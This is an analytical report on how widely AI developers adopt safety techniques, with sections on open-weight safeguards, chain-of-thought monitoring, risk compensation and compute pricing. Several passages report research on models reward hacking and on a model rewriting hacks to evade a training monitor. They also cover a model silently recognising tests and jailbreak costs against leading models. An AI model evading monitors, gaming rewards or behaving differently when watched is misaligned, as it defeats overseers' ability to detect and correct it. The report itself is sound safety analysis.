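Many safeguards on closed models depend on the developer running the model. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor or ban the users of downloaded copies, or withdraw the model. Classifiers that run alongside the model, like Anthropic's, protect users of a downloaded copy only if whoever runs it installs them.

A model keeps its safety training when its parameters are shared, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, including by further training. Some safeguards are weak to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

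Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training. One approach, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that some newer approaches have not yet been demonstrated on frontier-scale models.

A more promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that this builds safeguards that resist tampering. *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly, though the report judges protections for open-weight models immature overall. However, a capable model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone supplies in a prompt, which the *Framework*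 also counts as a weakness of unlearning.

Moonshot filtered out data related to hacking before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of offensive cyber ability, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified the result, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. But filtering, unlike an outside monitor, reduces hacking ability in every downloaded copy from the start, however careless the user is.

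How much of the risk a safeguard covers depends on who would want to remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of users keep a model's refusal training, but the other 1% account for 95% of the misuse risk. The safeguard then covers only 5% of that risk. But few users want to be deceived, so training that makes a model honest with the person running it could cover most of the copies that matter, unless further training for another purpose accidentally weakens it.

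*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open-weight models misses the deeper problem. Many companies let customers train closed models further, and researchers have undone safety training that way too. This is a good reason not to assign full adoption to every closed model. But a company that hosts the training can screen customers' data, monitor how they use the resulting model and shut down a harmful copy. It can also stop offering the service, whereas nobody can recall model weights that have been downloaded.

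### Weighing the two effects of openness

Openness also helps techniques spread. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open-weight models, and advances in closed systems often inform open research. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers outside the large companies can test a monitor or a training method on an open-weight model without asking permission, which should raise both technical success and adoption.

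Suppose closed systems carry an 8% risk of catastrophe, and developers use a safety technique on the systems that account for 40% of that risk. If the technique halves the risk from those systems, it removes 1.6 percentage points and leaves 6.4%. Now suppose open-weight releases help the technique spread to systems that account for 60% of the risk from closed systems, but add 2 points of risk from open systems on which nobody uses it. The technique then removes 2.4 points, but the total risk rises from 6.4% to 7.6% because of the open systems.

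Across all systems, *a* has risen from 0.40 to 0.48, although the world has become more dangerous. In this illustration, the releases are a benefit only if they add less than 0.8 points of risk, but a modeller who included only the change in *a* would count them as a benefit regardless. The 0.8-point limit would be higher if openness helped many techniques at once, as it plausibly does. It would be lower if attackers used open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises.

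The balance also depends on which models developers release. A model well behind the frontier adds little new danger and may be good enough for testing most monitors and training methods. A model close to the frontier adds more risk, and its extra benefit for safety is limited to research that needs a model that capable. Developers can also spread a technique through papers, code and safety datasets without releasing new weights.

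## What the record of adopted techniques shows

Developers have already decided whether to use several safety techniques. How often they chose to do so can give a modeller a base rate, which serves as a starting value for *a*. The modeller can then adjust it for the alignment tax, competition and the law.

The most detailed comparison of present practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers up to June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A panel of seven experts graded them. For risk assessment, which mostly covers testing models before release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. The evidence the institute collected for the panel is more useful for estimating adoption than the grades,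 which depend on how much the panel thinks companies ought to do.

### Training methods

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced training from human feedback in 2017, using it on simulated robots and game-playing programs. OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was trained this way, its standard model for customers in early 2022, about four and a half years later. The technique then spread much faster. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had chatbots trained with human feedback.

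The method was expensive at first, but it led to a product people wanted to use. Companies hurried to adopt it only after ChatGPT had shown that products made with it would sell, which fits the argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that competition drove the method's spread.

It is hard to judge how faithfully companies apply training on human feedback, because each company chooses its own raters and tells them what to reward. According to the Future of Life Institute, deception and manipulation both increased in xAI's tests of Grok 4.1. Even if nearly every developer trains on human feedback, some of their models can still become less honest.

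Anthropic introduced training from written principles in a December 2022 paper. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and AI feedback then replaces some of the human ratings. This costs less than paying people to rate every answer. About three months later, Anthropic released Claude, which it had trained this way. A year after the paper, Google reported using a loosely similar method to make some of the training data for its first Gemini models. Two years after the paper, OpenAI described training its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules.

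Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a detailed account of how their models are supposed to behave, according to the institute. Publishing one doesn't prove that a company trains on it, and Google's case suggests that a company can train on written rules without publishing a full set. But if the rules are secret, nobody outside the company can check whether the model follows them.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

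A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could do serious harm, either by helping someone or on its own. In one of the first, in 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. By spring 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all reported testing their main models for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. All but xAI also tested whether a model could automate AI research. Z.ai published a score on a cyber benchmark, but presented it as a measure of how good its model was.

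Testing a model for danger can save a developer money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind checks whether a model without protections could cause severe harm, and adds protections against misuse only if it could. If the tests find no such risk, the company avoids the alignment tax on those protections. This saving is a good reason to run the tests, but it also gives the company an incentive not to look too hard for danger.

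A test lowers risk only if a bad result changes what the developer does. The panel mainly criticized xAI because nothing in its procedures connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision. A modeller who counts xAI as an adopter should therefore give its tests a very low *e*.

Even the careful developers don't always run the tests in their strongest form. Anthropic acknowledges that recent models have reached the top of the scale on nearly all of its hacking exercises, so the exercises can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is. In reaching its verdict on automated AI research for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on a trend in general capability and the responsible officer's judgement, and used the results of specific research tasks only as background. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests, although it disclosed the changes.

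The most realistic way to test whether a model helps people develop weapons is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. None of the nine developers reported one for the main model the institute assessed. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. The count is a little unfair to Anthropic, which reported two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model. Skipping the trials is easier to defend for Opus 4.7, because it is less capable than Mythos Preview.

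Commercial value probably explains part of the pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while benchmarking for responsible AI is not keeping up. Developers can advertise a model with a high score in programming but not with one in virology.

### Outside testing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported letting outsiders test their main models before release. Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no details for the other four companies.

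The same evaluators often work for several companies. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and Irregular, which specialises in hacking, each worked with OpenAI and Meta. Techniques can spread this way without each developer having to learn them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI offered a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Both companies have the final say over what their own reports include about the findings. Outside testers may get less time when releases come quickly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic gave testers only days, and that Claude did most of the company's own evaluation with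 little human supervision.

Outside tests can also finish too late to cover some of the risk. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, while Meta said that its outside tests finished before wide internal use. In the formula for adoption, OpenAI's tests cover none of the risk from internal use before they finished. As an illustration, if internal use carried 40% of OpenAI's total risk, and half of that came before the tests finished, outside testing could cover at most 80% of the total.

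Anthropic has tried to fill this gap with a review of its own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The delay is small, but a day is very little time to find a rare problem. Anthropic later wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally.

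None of the nine developers reported having independent experts check the quality of its safety evaluations. Such a review might cost a large company almost nothing compared with training a model. Companies may avoid it because an unfavourable review would be embarrassing, or because reviewers would need to see confidential results. Illinois's yearly audits will include some of this checking from 2028. The lack of reported reviews so far is a reason not to predict adoption from money and computing power alone.

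### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Companies began selling reasoning models in late 2024. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed in *CoT Monitoring* that a second model could monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT) for misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi quotes their warning in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that training a model's reasoning to meet specific criteria can teach the model to hide its intent. The researchers advised developers of frontier models not to put strong training pressure on the CoT.

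This advice conflicts with *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which in 2024 praised rewarding each step of a model's chain of thought as good for both capability and alignment. A company that adopted that technique could have made the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring it later wanted to do.

By spring 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all reported tests involving their models' written reasoning. Meta tested whether it could monitor its model reliably, though the institute's summary doesn't include the method. These are modest forms of adoption. Google DeepMind, for example, measured whether the reasoning was legible. Monitoring requires legible reasoning, but measuring legibility is a smaller step than having a monitor read every agent's work.

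Anthropic also tested its monitoring of training. According to its risk report for Mythos Preview, a key part of the monitor reliably flagged about 90% of the reward hacks the company tried. A reward hack is a way of earning the reward in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples the monitor had caught. After one attempt at each, the monitor still rated every one a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were rated less than severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

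### The same mistake at two companies

Adopting a policy against training on the chain of thought did not ensure that it was followed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company had continued to avoid training on its models' reasoning. But in the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

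Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. The loss of fidelity could be larger or smaller than 8%. The monitor could be much weaker everywhere if the model learned a general habit of leaving out incriminating thoughts, but would be as good as before if it learned no such habit.

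Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this was at least the second independent error. An earlier one had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that setting up a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

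The essay suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 99.98%. If 0.01% are faulty, the chance is only 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. The larger error was therefore easy to catch by hand, but the smaller one required an automated check, such as altering only the reasoning in many samples and seeing whether the reward changes.

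Redwood Research doesn't treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report relies little on readable reasoning. The essay also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI has since disclosed that, using a new automated system, it discovered it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judges that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying those models.

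Both companies wanted to follow the technique and had to give up almost nothing to do so, but both got it wrong across several models without noticing. A modeller who took their stated policies as proof of use would have set fidelity at 1. Redwood Research adds that a protocol for controlling AI is roughly as effective as its weakest point, because a capable model might find the small share of its work that nobody monitors. A monitor that covers 95% of the work could then prevent far less than 95% of what it was meant to prevent.

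### Interpretability in audits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published influential work on this in 2020, and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. In September 2025, about five years after the OpenAI work, Anthropic announced that its pre-release safety tests for a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, included interpretability for the first time.

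Interpretability can reveal things that monitoring a model's written reasoning would miss. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools found Mythos Preview suspecting it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, without writing this down. If a model behaves better when it expects a test, ordinary evaluations will make it look safer than it is.

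The institute's summaries of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta tested for scheming don't mention interpretability. These companies may use it without reporting it, but Anthropic is the only one of the nine that has clearly adopted it. The technique requires specialists and access to a model's internals, so a developer can't adopt it just by hiring Apollo Research to test a finished product through the usual interface. Some of the index's reviewers also argue that "detection is not prevention" and question how much interpretability would help.

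Another weakness of Anthropic's audits, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

### Techniques that developers left unused

Unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge in a trained model instead of removing it. Shah and colleagues call full removal technically elusive, and think it may harm beneficial uses too much for a company to adopt it. Part of this problem belongs in *s*, because the technique doesn't yet work well enough, and part in *a*, because a biology company would object to a model that had lost its knowledge of virology. Anthropic still pursued the underlying aim when it experimented with reducing hacking ability while training Opus 4.7.

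Shah and colleagues also prefer techniques that are easy to add to how models are currently built, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and want to be able to put protections in place quickly. Research that depends on a different kind of AI system therefore has a much lower chance of adoption at Google DeepMind, even if its guarantees are better.

The clearest example of a technique that worked and went unused is OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT's text, though it has little to do with catastrophe. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise the text. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and had been ready for about a year, but that OpenAI hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.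 Google did add watermarks to Gemini's text. Two companies can judge the same technique differently, and here the fear of losing customers to a rival was part of the reason.

### The cases side by side

| Technique | Origin and first use | Reported users among the nine | Cost to the developer | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017; standard at OpenAI by 2022 | Probably all | High at first, repaid by a better product | Depends on what raters reward |
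| Training from written principles | Anthropic, 2022; in Claude within months | At least three | Low, and saves on human ratings | Hard to check if the principles are secret |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | ARC Evals and OpenAI, 2022–23 | Five | Moderate, but can spare the cost of safeguards | Uneven, with some tests too easy |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI with outside testers, 2022–23 | Four | Up to three weeks of access, some fees | Short, and sometimes after internal use |
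| Checks on written reasoning | OpenAI, 2025 | Three, perhaps four | Low | Accidental training on reasoning at two companies |
| Interpretability in audits | OpenAI, 2020; Anthropic's audits from 2025 | One | Specialist staff and research | Unclear |
| Uplift trials | Trials with biology tasks, from about 2023 | None for the main models assessed | Weeks of work with human participants | Used, then mostly dropped |
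| Unlearning | Academic and company research | None clearly | Loss of useful abilities | Often hides knowledge |

The techniques spread at different speeds. Human feedback took years to reach a product, while OpenAI's work on written reasoning influenced tests at three companies in about a year. The techniques that spread quickly all fitted models that companies were already building.

### A rough base rate

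To turn these counts into values of *a*, a modeller has to decide how much of the risk each developer accounts for. The next table uses two illustrative sets of weights. In the first, all nine developers carry equal risk. In the second, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each carry 20% of the risk, and the other five carry 4% each.

| Technique | Adoption with equal weights | Adoption if the four carry 80% |
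|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Outside testing | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Checks on written reasoning (three users) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Training from written principles | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability in audits | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Uplift trials and unlearning | 0 | 0 |

A modeller can then lower these values for fidelity by multiplying *a* by the share of the technique's benefit that survives in ordinary use, as long as *e* hasn't already been reduced for the same reason. Nobody has measured that share, but the cases above inform a guess of 0.5 to 0.9. With that range, the four techniques at the top of the table with a lower alignment tax have an adoption of about 0.2 to 0.75, and those with a higher tax have 0 to 0.2. Human feedback has 0.9 or more because it made the product better.

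In the illustrative research programme at the start of this report, each 0.1 of adoption is worth 750 microdooms. A technique with a low alignment tax would then be worth about 1,500 to 5,600 microdooms, and one with a high tax at most 1,500. Someone who needs a single starting value for adoption might choose 0.5 for a low-tax technique and 0.1 for a high-tax one. The 0.2 in the original example was therefore optimistic for a high-tax technique and pessimistic for a low-tax one.

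These two values also give a check on the threshold formula. Suppose the high-tax techniques have 20 times the tax of the low-tax ones, and a low-tax technique's tax equals the median W. Adoption of 0.5 for the low-tax techniques and 0.1 for the high-tax ones then requires σ to be about 2.3, compared with 1 in the earlier examples. With σ = 1, adoption of the high-tax techniques would have been almost zero. The record is too limited to determine σ, but it suggests that developers differ more in the tax they will accept than the earlier examples assumed.

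The range for costly techniques comes from only three cases. Even if each had an independent 63% chance of wide adoption, there would be a 5% chance that none of them achieved it. The result also depends on which companies the index includes. It leaves out Moonshot AI, for example, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December.

The record also over-represents adopted techniques, since people remember training on human feedback and forget methods that were never used outside research. Suppose 30 techniques had worked equally well in research, but developers had taken up only six, with an average adoption of 0.6, and nobody had used the rest. Average adoption across all 30 would be 0.12. Adoption may be even lower for research from outside the companies, because the four techniques in the record for training models or examining their reasoning and internals all came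 from researchers at frontier developers. A university group with no contacts at a developer should therefore assume a lower base rate of adoption than a team whose colleagues train the model.

Most of the evidence is what companies have chosen to disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify their claims. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) compared 13 AI developers. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The counts of adopted techniques could be too low if companies use techniques they don't report, or too high if they use the reported ones badly.

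Independent tests can correct some of this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no general weakness that FAR.AI could find for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok failed for $24 in its weakest area. All four developers would count as having adopted safeguards against misuse, but the strength of those safeguards differs by more than a hundredfold.

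Finally, developers made these choices about systems much less dangerous than those in research value models. Most widely adopted techniques either improved the product or tested it, and none required a developer to give up much of its lead. A technique for controlling superhuman AI may have a far higher tax, which would put it near the bottom of the costly range or below it. A frightening accident could raise W at the same time, but the record includes no accident on that scale.

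## When cheaper safety leads developers to take more risk

A developer can adopt a technique, use it faithfully and still lower the risk by less than the product formula predicts, because safer systems give the developer a reason to deploy more. Economists call this risk compensation, where people take more risk because a measure has made each action safer.

Suppose a technique halves the risk of each deployment. If the developer then deploys 60% more, its total risk is 0.5 × 1.6, or 80% of what it was, so the technique removes only 20%. If the developer deploys twice as much, the technique removes nothing. And if the developer wouldn't have deployed at all without the technique, total risk rises. (These numbers are illustrative.)

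A technique with effectiveness e stops lowering risk once deployment grows by e / (1 − e). That is growth of 900% for e = 0.9 but only 25% for e = 0.2, so a modest expansion can cancel the benefit of a weak technique.

### The developer's choice

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell models one AI developer. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where exp is the exponential function. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + b, where b is how much better it considers life without advanced AI than a catastrophe. (Trammell calls this k.) It therefore maximises

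exp(−C/S) × (C + b)

The developer's best choice is C = S − b, or zero if S is less than b. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the probability of catastrophe after the developer has chosen C.

| Safety work, S | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 1, and C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 78% | 63% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 67% | 63% | 59% | 26% |
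| 30 | 64% | 63% | 62% | 10% |

If the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe (b = −1), the added risk it takes offsets only part of the gain from safety work. If it considers the two equally bad, the added risk offsets the whole gain. In the more plausible case, where it considers a catastrophe worse (b = 1), the added risk exceeds the gain, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

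This happens because safety work reduces the risk that added capability brings. If S doubles, the developer can double C without changing its chance of survival. Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who may buy more carrots (capability) and fewer potatoes (survival) when the price of carrots falls.

The last column is more realistic because what a developer can gain by being reckless is usually limited. Trammell's example is aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

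Trammell concludes that compensation will typically be more than full if the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and safety concerns keep C far below the level the developer would otherwise choose. But he expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because people take time to respond. For example, if the danger lasts 24 months and the developer doubles its deployment only after 12 months, a technique that halves the risk of each deployment still removes a quarter of the total risk.

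The developer may also overestimate how much risk a technique removes. Suppose it wants to keep its total risk constant and believes the technique removes 80% of the risk of each deployment. It will then deploy five times as much. If the technique removes only 50%, total risk rises to 2.5 times what it was. Companies can encourage this mistake. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some companies present capability advances as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway.

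### Whether developers are holding back

One commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that the model applies to AI, because it requires developers to be showing "meaningful restraint". If companies are already going as fast as they can, making systems safer can't make them go faster, so safety work is simply good. Trammell replied that there wasn't much restraint yet, but that there was a good chance this would change as AI became more powerful and dangerous.

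Developers have shown some restraint since, such as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a training method kept the model within its authorised scope, OpenAI could release it and expose the public to any dangers the company hadn't noticed.

Wei Dai makes a general argument of this kind in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while those problems remain unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure enough that leaders may deploy anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai thinks such work has low or even negative expected value. He would rather researchers made illegible problems legible.

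Several commenters denied that leaders wait for solutions. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Dai also anticipates Paul Christiano's reply that researchers may first have to solve some legible problems to gain the skills for the harder ones.

Whether Dai is right about a particular problem depends on how likely the developer is to wait. Suppose a system has a visible fault with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a hidden one with a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the total risk is 28%. If the developer would deploy regardless, fixing the visible fault lowers the risk from 28% to 10%. If the developer would wait indefinitely unless the fault were fixed, the fix raises the risk from zero to 10%. With these illustrative numbers, the fix reduces the overall risk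 if the chance that the developer would otherwise wait is below about 64%.

This calculation leaves out rivals. If a developer abandons a deployment, its customers may turn to another company with a less careful system. Suppose the repaired system would carry a 10% risk, and without it there is a 50% chance that a rival would deploy a system with a 28% risk. The expected risk without the fix is then 14%, so the fix lowers risk even though the developer would otherwise have waited.

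Some research also makes developers more cautious. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. That matters most when companies are generally holding back, because the main danger is then one company that underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Trammell agrees that evaluations that reveal danger work differently from techniques that reduce it, and suggests using evaluations to avoid risk compensation. But a weak evaluation that finds no danger could falsely reassure a developer and make it less cautious.

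### Cheaper computing power

A funder or government might try to make safety more affordable by giving AI companies cheap computing power, but companies can use it for capability too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster hurts all the companies.

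Performance grows with the computing power a company spends on it, raised to the power β. For safety, the equation is

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A is how productive safety spending is. θ is how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance improves, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by some factor, its safety odds are multiplied by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and α and β are both 0.5. Doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 83% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 77% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line, θ = α/β, for identical companies that respond to one another. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely when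 θ is below that line and more likely when it is above.

The effect of making safety cheaper for only one company is even harder to predict. A small discount can make a disaster more likely because the rival cuts precautions to keep up, but a large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured company can spend heavily on safety. That result depends on the prize being fixed, so that the leader gains nothing from performing better once it is sure to win.

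Giving a modest discount to the more careful company can be the wrong choice, because the careless company responds by cutting corners and the careful one may not be able to make up for it. If the careless company gets the discount instead, its lead relieves some of the pressure to compete, so it can spend more on safety, and its careful rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

In one of the paper's examples, one company considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does, and the discount halves the price of computing power. Giving the discount to the less careful company produces more safety at every value of θ shown. In another example, where safety spending is ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive, giving it to the more careful company produces more safety once θ is high enough.

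The answer also depends on why a company is careful. If it believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the careful company should get the discount, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption is doubtful, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model also relies on it.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving a simplified model for many combinations of values, so the claims describe patterns in that model and are not mathematical proofs. A summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, recommends attaching conditions, such as giving a discount only to companies that pass a safety audit, which would reward adoption directly.

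### Whether safety research sped up AI

Safety research can also increase risk by making AI more useful, even if no developer becomes less cautious. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he defends the work as a basis for more ambitious alignment methods. His "wild guess" is that his work on feedback and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

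One critic in the comments thought the damage was much greater. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of its success to feedback training. Christiano answered that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that other people would have developed feedback training anyway. He also thought the public was bound to discover soon how capable language models had become.

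The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) as a test of the first point. Microsoft had apparently released it without feedback training, and he thought the result wasn't commercially viable. This is some evidence that the alternatives were worse, but it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had sped things up by 8 to 16 weeks, and he worried even more about the other companies it had drawn into the race.

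Even the smaller disagreement could decide whether a research programme is worth funding. Suppose each month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1,000 microdooms, and a programme is worth 1,500 microdooms before any speed-up. If the programme brings powerful AI forward by four weeks, it loses about 900 microdooms and is still worth doing. If it brings AI forward by eight weeks, it loses about 1,800 and does more harm than good. (The microdoom values are illustrative, and the real estimates were for ChatGPT as a whole, so feedback training accounts for only part of them.)

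### Evidence from cars, sport and a race game

In a classic 1975 study, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of safety measures found little or no such offset, though Trammell notes that drivers may take years to change their habits, which would make the effect hard to detect. He finds the evidence of this effect especially strong in NASCAR motor racing, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

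AI companies probably resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because a small gain in speed can be worth a lot to them. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, whereas a racing driver who crashes suffers much of the harm personally.

Changes in behaviour can offset gains in efficiency as well as safety, since people use more of something when it costs less. *Position* (2026) reports an estimate that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gases over their life cycle than ordinary electric cars, despite driving more efficiently. Increased use is one reason, but the estimate also includes manufacturing and infrastructure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of increased use.

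Fernández Domingos and Han's race game provides a rough test. Players chose the unsafe option somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%, but the average risk they took was still much lower, at about 6% compared with 34%. The safer conditions reduced the average risk by 81%, slightly less than the 83% reduction expected if players had behaved the same way in both groups.

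That is very little compensation, but the game didn't allow much more. Players in the 10% group who chose the unsafe option every time would have faced only a 10% risk. A real company has many more ways to offset a safety improvement, such as releasing a more capable model or selling to more customers. Trammell knew of no attempt to measure compensation for existential risks.

### A compensation term

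To include compensation in the product formula, a modeller can replace e with

e* = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 + g)

where g is the proportional increase in deployment, weighted by how dangerous the deployed systems are, that the technique causes. In the illustrative research programme worth 1,500 microdooms, e is 0.5. The value falls to 1,200 microdooms if g is 0.2, to 600 if g is 0.6, and to zero if g is 1. If g is 1.5, the programme adds 750 microdooms of risk.

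The same term applies to research that makes developers more cautious. An evaluation may not make any system safer, so e = 0, but if it leads a developer to cut deployment by 20%, g = −0.2 and e* = 0.2.

A percentage increase can't represent a deployment that would otherwise not have happened. For those cases the modeller can subtract

s × c × n × (r − r₀)

Here n is the chance that a working technique leads to such a deployment, r is the new system's risk of catastrophe, and r₀ is the expected risk from whatever would have taken its place. With s = 0.3, c = 0.5, n = 0.1 and r = 2%, the programme loses 300 microdooms if nothing would have replaced the deployment. If there were a 50% chance that a rival would have deployed a system with a 3% risk, r₀ would be 1.5% and the loss would be 75 microdooms. A modeller who already includes a general probability of harm, as Rethink Priorities does,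 should check that it doesn't already cover this effect.

Compensation also varies between developers. In the earlier example, four careful developers account for 20% of the risk and a reckless one for 80%. Suppose the technique has e = 0.5, and the careful developers had been holding back and respond by deploying 80% more. Their e* is then 0.1, so their adoption removes only 2% of the total risk instead of 10%. The reckless developer was already deploying nearly as much as it wanted, so its g might be only 0.1. Its adoption would then remove 36% of the total risk, 18 times as much as the careful developers' adoption, although the reckless developer accounts for only four times as much of the risk.

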